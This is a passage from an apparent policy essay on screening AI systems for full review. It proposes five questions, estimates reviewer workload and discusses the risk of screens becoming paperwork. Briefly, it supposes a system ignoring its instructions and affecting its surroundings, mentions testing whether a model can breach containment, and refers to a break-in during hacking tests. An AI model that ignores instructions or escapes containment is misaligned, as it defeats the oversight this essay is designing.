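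| Address-extraction tool for enforcement | No | Yes | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Drug-discovery model | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unreleased frontier model under test | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the other tests, the number of affected people matches audience most often. Both flag the companion chatbot and the web-navigation chatbot, though the web-navigation chatbot probably needs no more than basic checks. Audience misses all four internal systems, but at least two other tests flag each one.

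Decision effect catches the benefits model and the address tool but misses the companion chatbot and the two systems with dangerous capabilities. Among the four internal systems, capability catches the two with dangerous capabilities and misses the benefits model and the address tool. A rule that replaced audience with decision effect alone would therefore miss a different set of systems.

The last column separates the web-navigation chatbot from the other five, but it relies on hindsight. Before the Dutch scandal, an official at Toeslagen might have said that parents could appeal and that staff would soon notice a mistake. Six well-known examples also can't show how accurate any of these tests would be across thousands of ordinary systems.

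### A short screen, then a full review

Since each test misses something, a rule could apply all five briefly and examine a system closely if it trips any one of them. The first step would be a short form for every system, whether its users are the public, staff or developers:

1. Could the output decide or narrow down who gets a benefit, a job, medical care or a visit from the police?
2. Could a single fault cost at least 10,000 people money, care or a legal right?
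3. Could the system help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack?
4. If it ignored its instructions, could it change anything outside its own environment?
5. Could a serious error last more than a month, or be impossible to undo?

"Don't know" would count as yes, so an organisation gains nothing by failing to investigate. The second question includes a minimum loss because a test based only on the number of people would send the web-navigation chatbot for review. With the minimum, the chatbot's owner could answer no to every question, and the chatbot would only need an entry in a register and an occasional check. The other five systems would go to full review.

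Overlapping questions give some protection against honest mistakes. OpenAI would probably have answered no to the fourth question before the Hugging Face break-in, but it could hardly have answered no to the third for models that were taking a hacking test.

A full review would examine the data, the method, what staff do with the output and how people can appeal. Its depth should depend on the answers on the form. A benefits score needs a statistician and someone to check real decisions, while a hacking test needs someone to try to breach its containment. The form would also have to cover ordinary software that decides cases, because otherwise it would miss a system like Robodebt.

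The 3,611 uses in the US government's 2025 inventory give a sense of the workload. Suppose the form takes one hour, a full review takes 80 hours and a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

| Approach | Full reviews | Total hours | Full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review only the 445 high-impact uses | 445 | 35,600 | 22 |
| Screen everything, 20% trip a test | 722 | 61,400 | 38 |
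| Screen everything, 40% trip a test | 1,444 | 119,100 | 74 |
| Review everything fully | 3,611 | 288,900 | 181 |

The screen would take just over two people to run. Nearly all the extra work comes from the reviews it triggers, so the cost depends mainly on how many systems trip a test. If 20% did, the government would need 16 more reviewers than for the high-impact uses alone. At €100,000 each, they would cost €1.6 million a year, about 11% of the harm from the single fraud score in the earlier invented example.

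The real number of systems is higher, because the inventory is incomplete and doesn't cover ordinary software. Some reviews would also take far longer than 80 hours. Reviewers short of time could start with systems that trigger several tests.

### When a screen becomes paperwork

Broad screens could produce thousands of AI forms that no one acts on, and critics can point to JPMorgan as a precedent. After its losses, the bank reported that the office behind the trades now had 260 risk limits. The Senate subcommittee doubted that this would help, since managers had generally ignored or explained away breaches when the portfolio had only five risk measures. The bank had also sent the OCC regular reports of the breaches, and the subcommittee found no sign that anyone there acted on them at the time.

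The form also gives officials an incentive to answer no to all five questions, because a single yes will bring 80 hours of work. Most systems are harmless, so a false answer would be hard to spot among thousands of true ones.

Random checks would help if there were enough of them. Suppose 20% of the systems trigger a test, leaving 2,889 that don't, and each year reviewers check a new random sample of those, spending a day on each system. If they check 5% a year, and a check always exposes a false answer, a dishonest official has about a 23% chance of being caught within five years. Checking 20% a year raises that to 67% and takes about three full-time staff.

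The checks would also need consequences. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, and a screening rule could require the same for a system whose owner gave a false answer. Reviewers would need the authority to enforce that, and they would have to use it. JPMorgan's reviewers were supposed to approve every value-at-risk model, yet they approved the new one despite faults they had already found.
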